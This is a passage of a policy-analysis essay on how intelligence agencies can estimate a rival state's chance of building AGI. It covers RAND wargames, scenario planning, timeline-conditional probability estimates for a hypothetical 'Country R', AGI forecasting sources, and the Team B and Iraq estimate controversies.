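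Sullivan and Feldman also point out that the axes affect one another. Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. They expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would "flip into racing mode overnight". Country R's late start may therefore not last long, and an analyst's correct report of a diffusion strategy in 2028 could be out of date by 2029.

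### Playing out a rival's AGI program

RAND has also turned scenarios into exercises called "Day After AGI". They follow a format researchers had already used to study nuclear proliferation and related intelligence questions, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In late 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs over the previous year, using nine scenarios.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the design the exercises share. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. In many runs, they play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world like today's except where the scenario changes it. After an expert briefing,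 the players ask questions, discuss their staffs' proposals and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn, the crisis worsens or takes an unexpected direction, and the players look back at their first response.

The scenario most relevant to threat assessment is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

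Girven describes the players across the series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Smith and colleagues give exact figures for "Robot Insurgency", in which AI agents that nobody controls carry out a huge cyberattack. Of the 50 people in its four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations. If "Two Moonshots" had a similar mix, its results reflect the thinking of policy researchers at least as much as officials' thinking.

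The players in "Two Moonshots" had to judge technical claims. The American company stated its claim openly, but China's was implicit in the 12-month timeline. In terms of the grid, players knew from the intelligence that China was bidding for AGI, but had to work out whether AGI was reachable that soon. A $200 billion budget is good evidence of what a government wants but much weaker evidence that it is right about the technology, and a worried official could easily miss the difference. This error is the reverse of mirror imaging, since the analyst adopts the rival's belief.

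The players' advice also depended on beliefs that intelligence on China could not confirm or refute. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

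The players' recommendations also depended on what each of them meant by AGI, because their definitions affected how much time they thought was left to act. If an analyst told such a committee that China might "have AGI within a year," each member would understand the warning differently.

The players wanted the government to be able to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. In "Robot Insurgency", many players noted that most AI experts work for private companies and that the government might need their help. But in "Two Moonshots", one such company was asking for support based on its own technical claim, so its experts could hardly judge that claim neutrally.

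These exercises are better evidence of what officials would need to know than of how well they would judge it. The notetakers recorded the issues that decided the discussion and the capabilities and plans that players wanted, but not how likely each player thought AGI was, so the results can't show whether two hours of play changed anyone's view of its feasibility. RAND also sets every crisis in the near future because AI is improving so fast, so a player who expects AGI in 2060 has to act as if a crisis were already here. "Two Moonshots" at least allowed such a player to say that the Chinese timeline was impossible.

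### Do scenarios improve judgment?

The psychological evidence is mixed. Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts for two decades, tested scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts broke the future of a country such as Canada into more and more specific possibilities, the probabilities they gave added up to more than one. Each possibility seemed plausible on its own. Experts who drew on many ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they were also the most susceptible to this error.

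When people are asked for a range that probably contains an unknown quantity, they usually make it too narrow. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker, who studied scenario planning in business, found that constructing scenarios led people to widen their ranges.

Both results may occur because imagining a future in detail makes it seem more likely. This helps someone who was too sure of one future, but harms someone whose probabilities were already about right.

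Suppose another analyst, E, starts with B's prior of 10% that the system is reachable by the end of 2030. E reads a vivid story for each of the four cells and then judges them one at a time, giving 20% to the contest, 15% to the late start, 40% to the expensive miss and 75% to the slow spread. These add up to 150%, so E divides each by 1.5, which leaves the top row with about 23%. E's estimate has more than doubled although E has learned nothing new about AI. If 10% was too low, the stories helped, but the exercise can't show whether it was.

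Details can also mislead by making a story easier to picture. A story in which R automates AI research in 2029 and then uses the system to break into foreign power grids must be less probable than the same story without the attack, because the attack also has to happen. But readers may well find the longer story more convincing.

Scenario writers know that readers may treat their scenarios as forecasts. Pavel and colleagues write that theirs are not predictions, and Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Even with such warnings, a hurried reader might see that three of the five scenarios selected by Cass-Beggs and da Mota include superintelligence by 2030 and infer a three-in-five chance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected these scenarios because governments have neglected the risks, so the proportion does not indicate how likely superintelligence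 is.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. Someone who sees only the title will miss that being ready for the worst is different from assuming it.

Scenarios can also correct the opposite mistake. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". B's reader, who was told 6%, may never have thought about what R would do with such a system. The story of the contest would at least make that reader do so, whatever its probability.

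### Policies that hold up in every future

Instead of ranking futures, some planners look for policies that would do reasonably well in all of them, an approach that RAND calls decisionmaking under deep uncertainty. A government whose experts disagree about AGI can adopt such policies without deciding who is right.

The players in "Robot Insurgency" did something similar. In the first turn they didn't know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had launched the attack, and the best response to one could rule out the best response to another. Preparing for a Chinese move against Taiwan, for example, would make close cooperation with China against a rogue AI very hard. So they also looked for "no-regret" measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centers.

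This approach also helps people who disagree about AGI itself. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussions, who included two members of Congress, disagreed about timelines but could still discuss what the US government should do about misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

In the Country R example, protecting the policymaker's own laboratories from theft would be useful in all four cells. So would an emergency line to R's government, since accidents with less capable AI could also cause a crisis. But a crash program to build the system before R does would fail by the deadline in the bottom row, and it might also provoke R into making a bid. Even in the top row, it would be less urgent if R had a diffusion strategy.

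Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. B's prior is 10%, so B should probably accept that governments need some plan. But the argument doesn't favor one plan over another. A crash program also carries a small chance of disaster, so someone could use the same reasoning to oppose it.

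Looking for policies that suit every future works best when the policies are cheap. Suppose the policymaker thinks the crash program is worth its cost only if there is at least a 50% chance that the system is reachable by the end of 2030. The program would be justified on A's estimate of 80% but not on B's 10%. The policymaker can't use the four stories to decide whether to fund it, because they contain no probabilities, and can't fund half of the program in the hope of suiting both analysts.

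## How is an estimate written so that it depends openly on AGI timelines?

The four stories about Country R contained no probabilities, and the headline estimates of 48% and 6% came without explanation. In a timeline-conditional estimate, analysts state how likely they think each AGI date is and what they judge about the rival if AGI arrives then. The policymaker can then see which numbers are about AI and which are about R.

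### The formula

The first version of A's estimate treated "reachable by the end of 2030" as a single condition. But a system that becomes reachable early in 2027 leaves R almost four years to build or copy it, while one that becomes reachable in December 2030 leaves R hardly any time. An analyst can allow for this by dividing the future into periods that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility, including "never". If R has the system by the deadline, it must have become reachable in exactly one of those periods, so the chances for the separate periods add up to the total:

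headline estimate = sum over all periods of (chance that the system becomes reachable in that period) × (rival's chance of having it by the deadline, if it becomes reachable in that period)

If H means that the rival has the system by the deadline, and T is the period in which the system becomes reachable, then P(H) = Σ P(T = t) × P(H | T = t), where the vertical bar means "given". This is the law of total probability, which holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so if two analysts disagree about P(H), they must disagree about the numbers on the right-hand side.

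The probability assigned to each period (its weight) is a judgment about AI in general, while the rival's chances within each period (the conditional chances) are mostly a judgment about the rival.

Analysts A and B agree on how R's chance of having the system by the end of 2030 depends on when the system becomes reachable. They put that chance at 75% if it becomes reachable in 2027–28, 45% if in 2029–30, and zero if later or never.

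| System becomes reachable | R's chance | A's weight | A's weight × R's chance | B's weight | B's weight × R's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 75% | 40% | 30% | 5% | 3.75% |
| 2029–30 | 45% | 40% | 18% | 5% | 2.25% |
| later or never | 0% | 20% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| **Headline estimate** | | | **48%** | | **6%** |

In the table, R's average chance is 60%, halfway between 75% and 45%, because A and B each divide their probability before 2031 evenly between the two periods. Suppose another analyst, F, has A's feasibility prior of 80% but puts 20% on 2027–28 and 60% on 2029–30. F's headline estimate is 15% + 27% = 42%, which is "unlikely" in ICD 203's terms, while A's is a "roughly even chance". F agrees with A about R and about whether the system is reachable by the end of 2030, but disagrees about when. Someone who divided F's headline estimate by 80% would wrongly conclude that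 F gave R a chance of 52.5%, not 60%, and thought less of R's program than A did.

### What would a chip embargo do?

Suppose the policymaker asks how much an embargo on advanced chips would reduce the threat. A and B agree that it would halve R's chance in each period, to 37.5% and 22.5%. With the weights unchanged, A's headline estimate falls from 48% to 24% and B's from 6% to 3%. In words, A's estimate goes from "roughly even chance" to "unlikely" and B's from "very unlikely" to "almost no chance".

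A and B do not disagree about embargoes, though their headline figures could suggest that A expects this one to achieve eight times as much as B does. The embargo lowers A's estimate by 24 points and B's by only 3 because A thinks R would pose a substantial threat without it, while B thinks the threat was small to begin with. The policymaker can now see that whether the embargo is worth the cost to chip exporters still depends on the weights.

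This calculation assumes that the embargo wouldn't change the dates, though it might if R's laboratories contribute much to progress elsewhere. It also assumes that A and B are judging what an embargo would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains how forecasters can mistake correlation for causation. For example, they may expect a weak economy when the Democrats win an election because a weak economy helps the Democrats win. Similarly, a government is most likely to impose an embargo on a rival that seems close to success. R's chance of success could therefore be higher in futures with an embargo than in those without one, even if embargoes work well. The policymaker should ask what R's chance would be with and without the embargo, all else being equal.

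### Watching AI progress anywhere

A and B now disagree only about the weights, which they can study without any reports on R. If a laboratory in any country demonstrates the system in 2028, both analysts put all their weight on the first row and give R 75%. If they agree at the end of 2028 that the system is still out of reach, they delete the first row and scale up the weights on the others. A's weight on 2029–30 becomes 67% and B's about 5%, so their headline estimates fall to 30% and about 2%. The gap between their estimates narrows from 42 points to zero in the first case and to about 28 in the second.

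A policymaker can't wait until 2028 for that, so A and B need earlier signs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest events that should make planners reconsider longer timelines, such as AI becoming able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

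Suppose A and B agree that the first sign has a 90% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if R's system is reachable by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The sign is then three times as likely if the system is reachable. If it appears, Bayes' rule raises A's feasibility prior from 80% to 92% and B's from 10% to 25%. If both still divide their weights evenly between the periods, their headline estimates become 55% and 15%. The gap narrows only from 42 points to 40, but B's estimate more than doubles. If the sign doesn't appear, the headline estimates fall to 22% and 1%.

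Some of the evidence for such signs is inside American companies, which US intelligence agencies may not be free to study.

### A model paragraph

A joint paper by A and B might put the estimate like this:

> If an AI system that can do most AI research work becomes possible to build in 2027 or 2028, Country R is likely (75%) to have one by the end of 2030. If that happens in 2029 or 2030, R has a roughly even chance (45%). If it does not happen by the end of 2030, R will not have one by then. We base these judgments on reporting about R's computing clusters, recruitment and spending, and we have moderate confidence in them. That reporting does not show when such a system will become possible to build, and our analysts disagree. One judges it very likely (80%) by the end of 2030, and so gives R a roughly even chance (48%) of having one by then. Another judges it very unlikely (10%), and so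 thinks R is very unlikely (6%) to have one. We have low confidence in both timelines. We would raise both analysts' estimates if AI began to complete research projects of several weeks without help, and lower them if larger training runs brought little improvement.

The paragraph follows ICD 203's rules on assumptions, indicators and confidence levels. The percentages are useful because ICD 203's bands meet at 45% and at 80%. An analyst could call 45% either "unlikely" or a "roughly even chance", and a reader shouldn't have to guess which side of the line the analyst meant.

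### Who supplies the dates?

The analysts who study R are probably not the best people to date AGI, so an agency might borrow its weights from forecasters.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. On the condition that they did agree, the experts' median date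 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

In late October 2026, the dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were much earlier. About 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system. About 1,900 gave a median of November 2030 for the first "general" one, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, the general system must pass a very hard Turing test, score highly on tests of academic knowledge and coding, and assemble a model Ferrari. Country R needs a system that can do research, so the Ferrari requirement makes the question harder but no more relevant.

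The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their superhuman researcher is the closest match for the system in the Country R question, though it is a somewhat higher bar than doing "most" AI research work.

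An agency that kept A and B's view of R but took its weights from the sources in the table below would get very different headline estimates depending on the source. The table assumes that probability is spread evenly between the dates each source gives, and counts anything before 2029 in the first period.

| Source of the dates | What the dates refer to | Resulting estimate for R |
|---|---|---|
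| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | a panel majority agrees that AGI exists | under 15% |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | a public announcement, with a robotics test | about 32% |
| Lifland and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | over 37% |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | a public announcement of a less capable system | at least 53% |

The first figure is an upper bound, because it places all of the experts' 20% in 2027–28, and the third and fourth are lower bounds. The estimates range from at most "very unlikely" to at least a "roughly even chance", though all four use the same judgments about R.

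### Why an agency can't just pick one

Differing definitions account for much of the spread in AGI forecasts. In the large survey of AI researchers cited in the first section, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labor, and that changing the framing within one definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But even people with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. An agency that used only the panel's median would discard the disagreement between experts,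 which is what it most needs to show.

The forecasts also depend on different conditions. The Metaculus questions are about when someone will develop, test and announce a system, so a forecaster should allow for regulation, a pause or a war. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear whether its own forecasts allowed for such things, and decided that its future forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". This is closer to what A and B mean by "reachable". Someone who mixed the two kinds of date would blame the technology for delays that governments caused, or governments for delays that came from the technology.

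Any choice would also go out of date quickly. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030 in February 2025. By late October 2025 the median had moved to June 2033, according to the page of a related question opened by Anthony (2020), and a year later it was November 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, a change that took about three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. An annual threat assessment that used the old date would have been more than a year off before the next edition came out.

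The November forecast moved even further, mostly because of a single report. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. The METR estimate was not about a foreign government, but an agency using these dates would have had to raise its warning about R that week.

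Zvi reads the same evidence more cautiously in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed down. Both forecasts give the first row of the Country R table more weight than A does.

An agency can't choose the source with the best record on AGI, because no AGI forecast has come true or failed yet. Sarma and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of the field. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and judges none of them especially reliable. Language models wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' review, under human direction and checking, which makes it an unusual source on independence. But its account of the gaps in the evidence matches that of the human reviewers.

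Forecasts of smaller AI milestones can be scored. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the companies promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The institute's panel also underestimated progress. Its experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

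This record is a reason to distrust B's weights, but it doesn't show that A's are right. According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting specialists regard the misses as one large correlated error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together, and expect forecasters to do better later. Company leaders also have money at stake in short timelines. They may have been right about the past 18 months for reasons that won't continue to apply through 2030.

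The agency's best course is probably to run its table with two or three sets of dates, name the source of each, and say which its own specialists find most credible and why. Sarma and colleagues would go further and stop debating precise probabilities. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and in their review Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the same way, to choose scenarios. That is good advice for contingency plans, which cost little, but deciding whether to fund the crash program still requires someone to judge how likely each set of dates is.

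### Can people forecast conditionally?

Researchers have tested conditional forecasts mostly to find out why people disagree about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute began with a conventional tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar and the institute, 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) forecast catastrophic risks over four months, in four stages that rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. They still disagreed widely at the end. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* gives the date for "advanced AI" as 2060 (90% range 2035–2120) for the superforecasters who answered and 2046 (2029–2097) for the experts.

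The institute then studied the disagreement directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their views the most. Each participant made conditional forecasts, stating what they would believe about 2100 if the answer was yes and if it was no. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. By their own estimates, the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

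The two groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The comparison isn't exact because this question covers more outcomes, but it suggests that much of their dispute was about timing. A and B have the same kind of dispute. Theirs is easier to resolve because their question will have an answer by 2030, but the small effect of the best crux suggests that an early sign may not be enough to resolve it.

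A second project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), tested how to choose better questions. The institute interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which showed how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interview questions that resolved in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, though that factor is uncertain because there were only eight judges. An agency could use the method by asking A and B separately which events by the end of 2027 would change their weights, then watching for the ones that would change them most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About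 the Future of AI Research* describes a survey wave that takes a similar approach, with questions about whether AI that improves AI will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

None of this research shows that conditional forecasts are accurate, and a researcher can score one only after its condition comes true. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's specialists thought they were still worse at these than the best human forecasters. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the effect. A researcher can't replay events in Country R this way, but could at least use the game to find out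 whether forecasters who judge ordinary questions well also judge conditional ones well.

### Objections

R's progress is evidence about feasibility, but the formula doesn't require the two to be independent, because analysts judge R's chance separately for each period. They do have to decide which numbers a piece of news should change. Suppose R completes an unexpectedly good training run, and B responds by raising R's chances to 85% and 55%. With the old weights, B's estimate would rise only from 6% to 7%. If B also takes the run as evidence about AI in general and doubles the weights on the two earlier periods to 10% each, the estimate becomes 14%. A reader can see that one point of the increase came from raising R's chances and seven from raising the weights, and an AI specialist who knows nothing about R can challenge the seven.

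Another objection is that nobody can observe in advance whether a system is "reachable". If one appears in 2029, it was reachable by 2029, but if none appears, it may have been impossible, or nobody may have tried hard enough. Forecasters get around this by choosing an event they can check, such as a public announcement on Metaculus or a vote of the institute's panel. A and B could likewise define the date as the first time any laboratory passes a stated test, but that would mislead if American laboratories pause while R's do not, or if someone builds the system in secret. The paper should therefore name the test and add a row for a pause, in which the system is within reach but the leading companies have stopped, so R has nobody to copy. R's chance in that row might be lower than 75%, or higher if the pause allowed it to catch up.

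Conditional chances are also hard to judge. B has to imagine a world in which the system becomes reachable by 2028, which B thinks is only 5% likely. AI would have advanced faster everywhere in that world, perhaps in R too, and B has to judge R as it would be there. The institute's specialists told Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters can't do this when asked to adopt a fast-timelines view, and instead raise every estimate about AI without working out what the view implies. People might make the same mistake. But an analyst who gives a single headline has made the same judgments without writing them down, and errors in the conditional chances affect the headline only in proportion to their weights. If both of R's chances are ten points too high, A's headline is eight points too high and B's only one. Moving ten points of weight from "later or never" to 2027–28 raises either headline by 7.5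 points. So B should spend most of the available time on the weights, while A needs to get both the weights and the conditional chances right.

The most practical objection is that busy readers quote only one number. Even forecasting specialists have this problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the Forecasting Research Institute's own blog post lost the nuance of its full report. According to Longterm Wiki, several major newspapers overstated the change in the AI Futures Project's forecast by comparing the most likely year in an old forecast with the median of a new one.

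Someone may quote the 75% without its "if", which would be more alarming than the original 48%. An agency can't prevent that, but it can write the condition into the sentence people are likely to quote, as the US agencies did in their sentence about Iran's missiles. It can also put A's and B's headlines in one sentence, so that anyone who quotes only one has to cut out the other. A reader with time for only one line could be given "R is likely to have the system by the end of 2030 if anyone can build it by 2028, but our analysts disagree about whether anyone can", which neither A nor B would object to.

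## Did stating assumptions openly change earlier intelligence estimates?

A joint paper by A and B would show the policymaker both of their timelines. Past disputes offer some evidence on whether that kind of openness changes an estimate. US officials argued over hidden assumptions about Soviet nuclear forces in 1976, about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan in 2011. Declassified documents and official inquiries cover the Soviet and Iraqi disputes in detail, but accounts of the Pakistan dispute depend mostly on what participants later told journalists.

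### Team B and the Soviet Union, 1976

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. It proposed that outside experts study the agencies' data to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the following year.

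The outsiders formed three teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the objectives team, led by the historian Richard Pipes. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B acknowledges that the organizers deliberately chose people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks to find out whether there was a good case for that view.

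Team B's criticism of the agencies was perceptive. Satellites and listening posts revealed much about Soviet missiles but little about what Soviet leaders wanted them for. Nobody can judge a weapon's importance without assuming something about its purpose, and analysts who avoid the subject usually fall into mirror imaging. Team B listed the assumptions it found in the estimates, which were that Soviet leaders wanted only to deter an attack, mainly reacted to American programs, would have liked to spend more on consumers, and considered nuclear superiority unrealistic. This was in effect a key assumptions check on the agencies' work, decades before the CIA's primer. Team B could also show that the assumptions had damaged the estimates. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to think Moscow wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles, but four years later they expected it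 to soon overtake the United States.

Team B then replaced their assumption with its own. It wrote of an "undeviating Soviet commitment" to what it called global hegemony and explained Soviet caution as a sign of temporary weakness, so either cautious or reckless behavior would confirm its theory. It took the leaders' speeches at home as statements of real intent, and assumed that anything milder they told Westerners in private was meant to influence foreign opinion. In a matrix of competing hypotheses, almost all the evidence would be consistent with a drive for hegemony, so almost none would help distinguish that hypothesis from the others.

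### The submarine detector nobody had seen

One of Team B's technical chapters is the closest parallel to the AGI problem in these cases, because it deals with whether a technology could work at all. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975, the agencies judged that the Soviets had little potential to find them in the next ten years.

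Team B pointed out that Moscow had invested heavily since the mid-1960s in detecting submarines without sound, for example by their magnetic effects or their wakes. Given this effort, it found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems.

A simpler explanation, which Team B did not discuss at this point, is that the methods didn't work well enough. If the problem were too hard, one would expect years of research with nothing to show for it. Team B's suggestion makes sense only to someone with a very high prior on feasibility, who already assumes that so much spending must have produced a working system.

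Bayes' theorem shows how much the missing evidence should have changed the estimate. Suppose an analyst gave a 30% chance that the Soviets had deployed a detector, and thought American intelligence had a 50% chance of noticing one that had been deployed. After finding nothing, the analyst should lower the 30% to about 18%. If American intelligence had no chance of noticing, the figure should stay at 30%, and in no case can finding nothing raise it.

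Team B reasoned more carefully about laser and particle-beam weapons. It concluded from the expense and vigor of Soviet research that Soviet leaders probably gave these weapons a better chance of early success than American leaders did. The research, like the $200 billion Chinese program in RAND's exercise, was good evidence of what the leaders believed but much weaker evidence that they were right.

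Team B was also right that the agencies had been overconfident about submarines. An unqualified negative forecast for ten years was unusual, and Team B suspected that readers would attribute it to a wish to protect the American submarine program. It asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the outcome.

### Does a rival team expose a prior or replace it?

A Senate subcommittee investigated the exercise without trying to decide who was right about the Soviet Union, and the Senate Intelligence Committee published the findings in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The senators thought the choice of members for the team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. That team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it should have been writing alternatives to the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists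 to debate prominent, articulate opponents, and someone leaked a garbled account to the press. The senators rejected a newspaper's claim that the challenge had reversed the official estimate.

The two technical teams did better. The senators found that these teams had a real exchange of views with the agencies' analysts and contributed constructively to the estimate. This may be because both sides can check claims about a narrow technical question, while almost any evidence can be read as fitting a view of a government's ultimate aims.

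Later judgments of Team B are mostly about whether its conclusions were true. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet affairs quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, wrote that virtually all of its criticisms proved wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) lists the report among the sources of an influential American belief that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first, and doubts that this ability would have brought the Soviets any real gain. By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror imaging and other faults that still affect American assessments. These views are compatible, since Team B could be right that the agencies had a hidden assumption but wrong about what to replace it with.

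So a rival team can expose the other side's prior while adding one of its own. If an agency asked a panel whose members all shared A's 80% to review B's paper on Country R, they would quickly find B's assumption about AGI. They would probably then write "roughly even chance" and treat it as a finding about R. In 1978, 24 years before the estimate on Iraq, the senators recommended drawing outside critics from a broad range of opinion and having estimates openly state differences of judgment and the assumptions behind them.

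### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, American investigators in the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical stockpile, and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991.

The prior belief was understandable. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and Iraq then spent years deceiving inspectors. The presidential WMD Commission, which investigated the failure in 2005, did not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq still had hidden weapons. Its *Case Study* criticizes how this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence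 as a sign of concealment.

According to The New York Times, the agencies agreed at the start of the Bush administration that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear program. In early 2001, they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes from Hong Kong. Most agencies decided that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, rather than for artillery rockets. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts who favored the centrifuge theory dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. The commission concluded that these analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". The Iraq Survey Group later decided that rockets were the best explanation.

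The estimate disclosed this dispute. The Energy Department, which has the government's own nuclear specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau both thought the tubes were probably not for a nuclear program. The State Department's dissent appeared in a box among the key judgments. The one-page summary written for the president also included both departments' doubts, according to the National Journal (2006).

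The Energy Department rejected the nuclear explanation of the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both. The WMD Commission found that the judgment about the program had rested chiefly on the tubes. There were other signs, such as Iraqi purchases of equipment and the activities of its nuclear scientists, but all the equipment had ordinary uses too. When analysts can drop the main evidence and keep the conclusion, they are probably relying on what they believed beforehand. Readers of the estimate could see the argument about the tubes, but not the presumption that nearly all the agencies shared.

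### Layers of judgment

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) identifies "layering" as another way uncertainty dropped out of assessments. Layering means building a new assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. The senators accept that this is often legitimate, but it goes wrong when analysts leave out the doubts about the earlier judgments.

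Their example is the estimate's claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it added in the past year. Analysts based this largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. They based that judgment largely on another, that a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Readers who saw only the tonnage could not know how much it depended on the analysts' interpretation of the truck.

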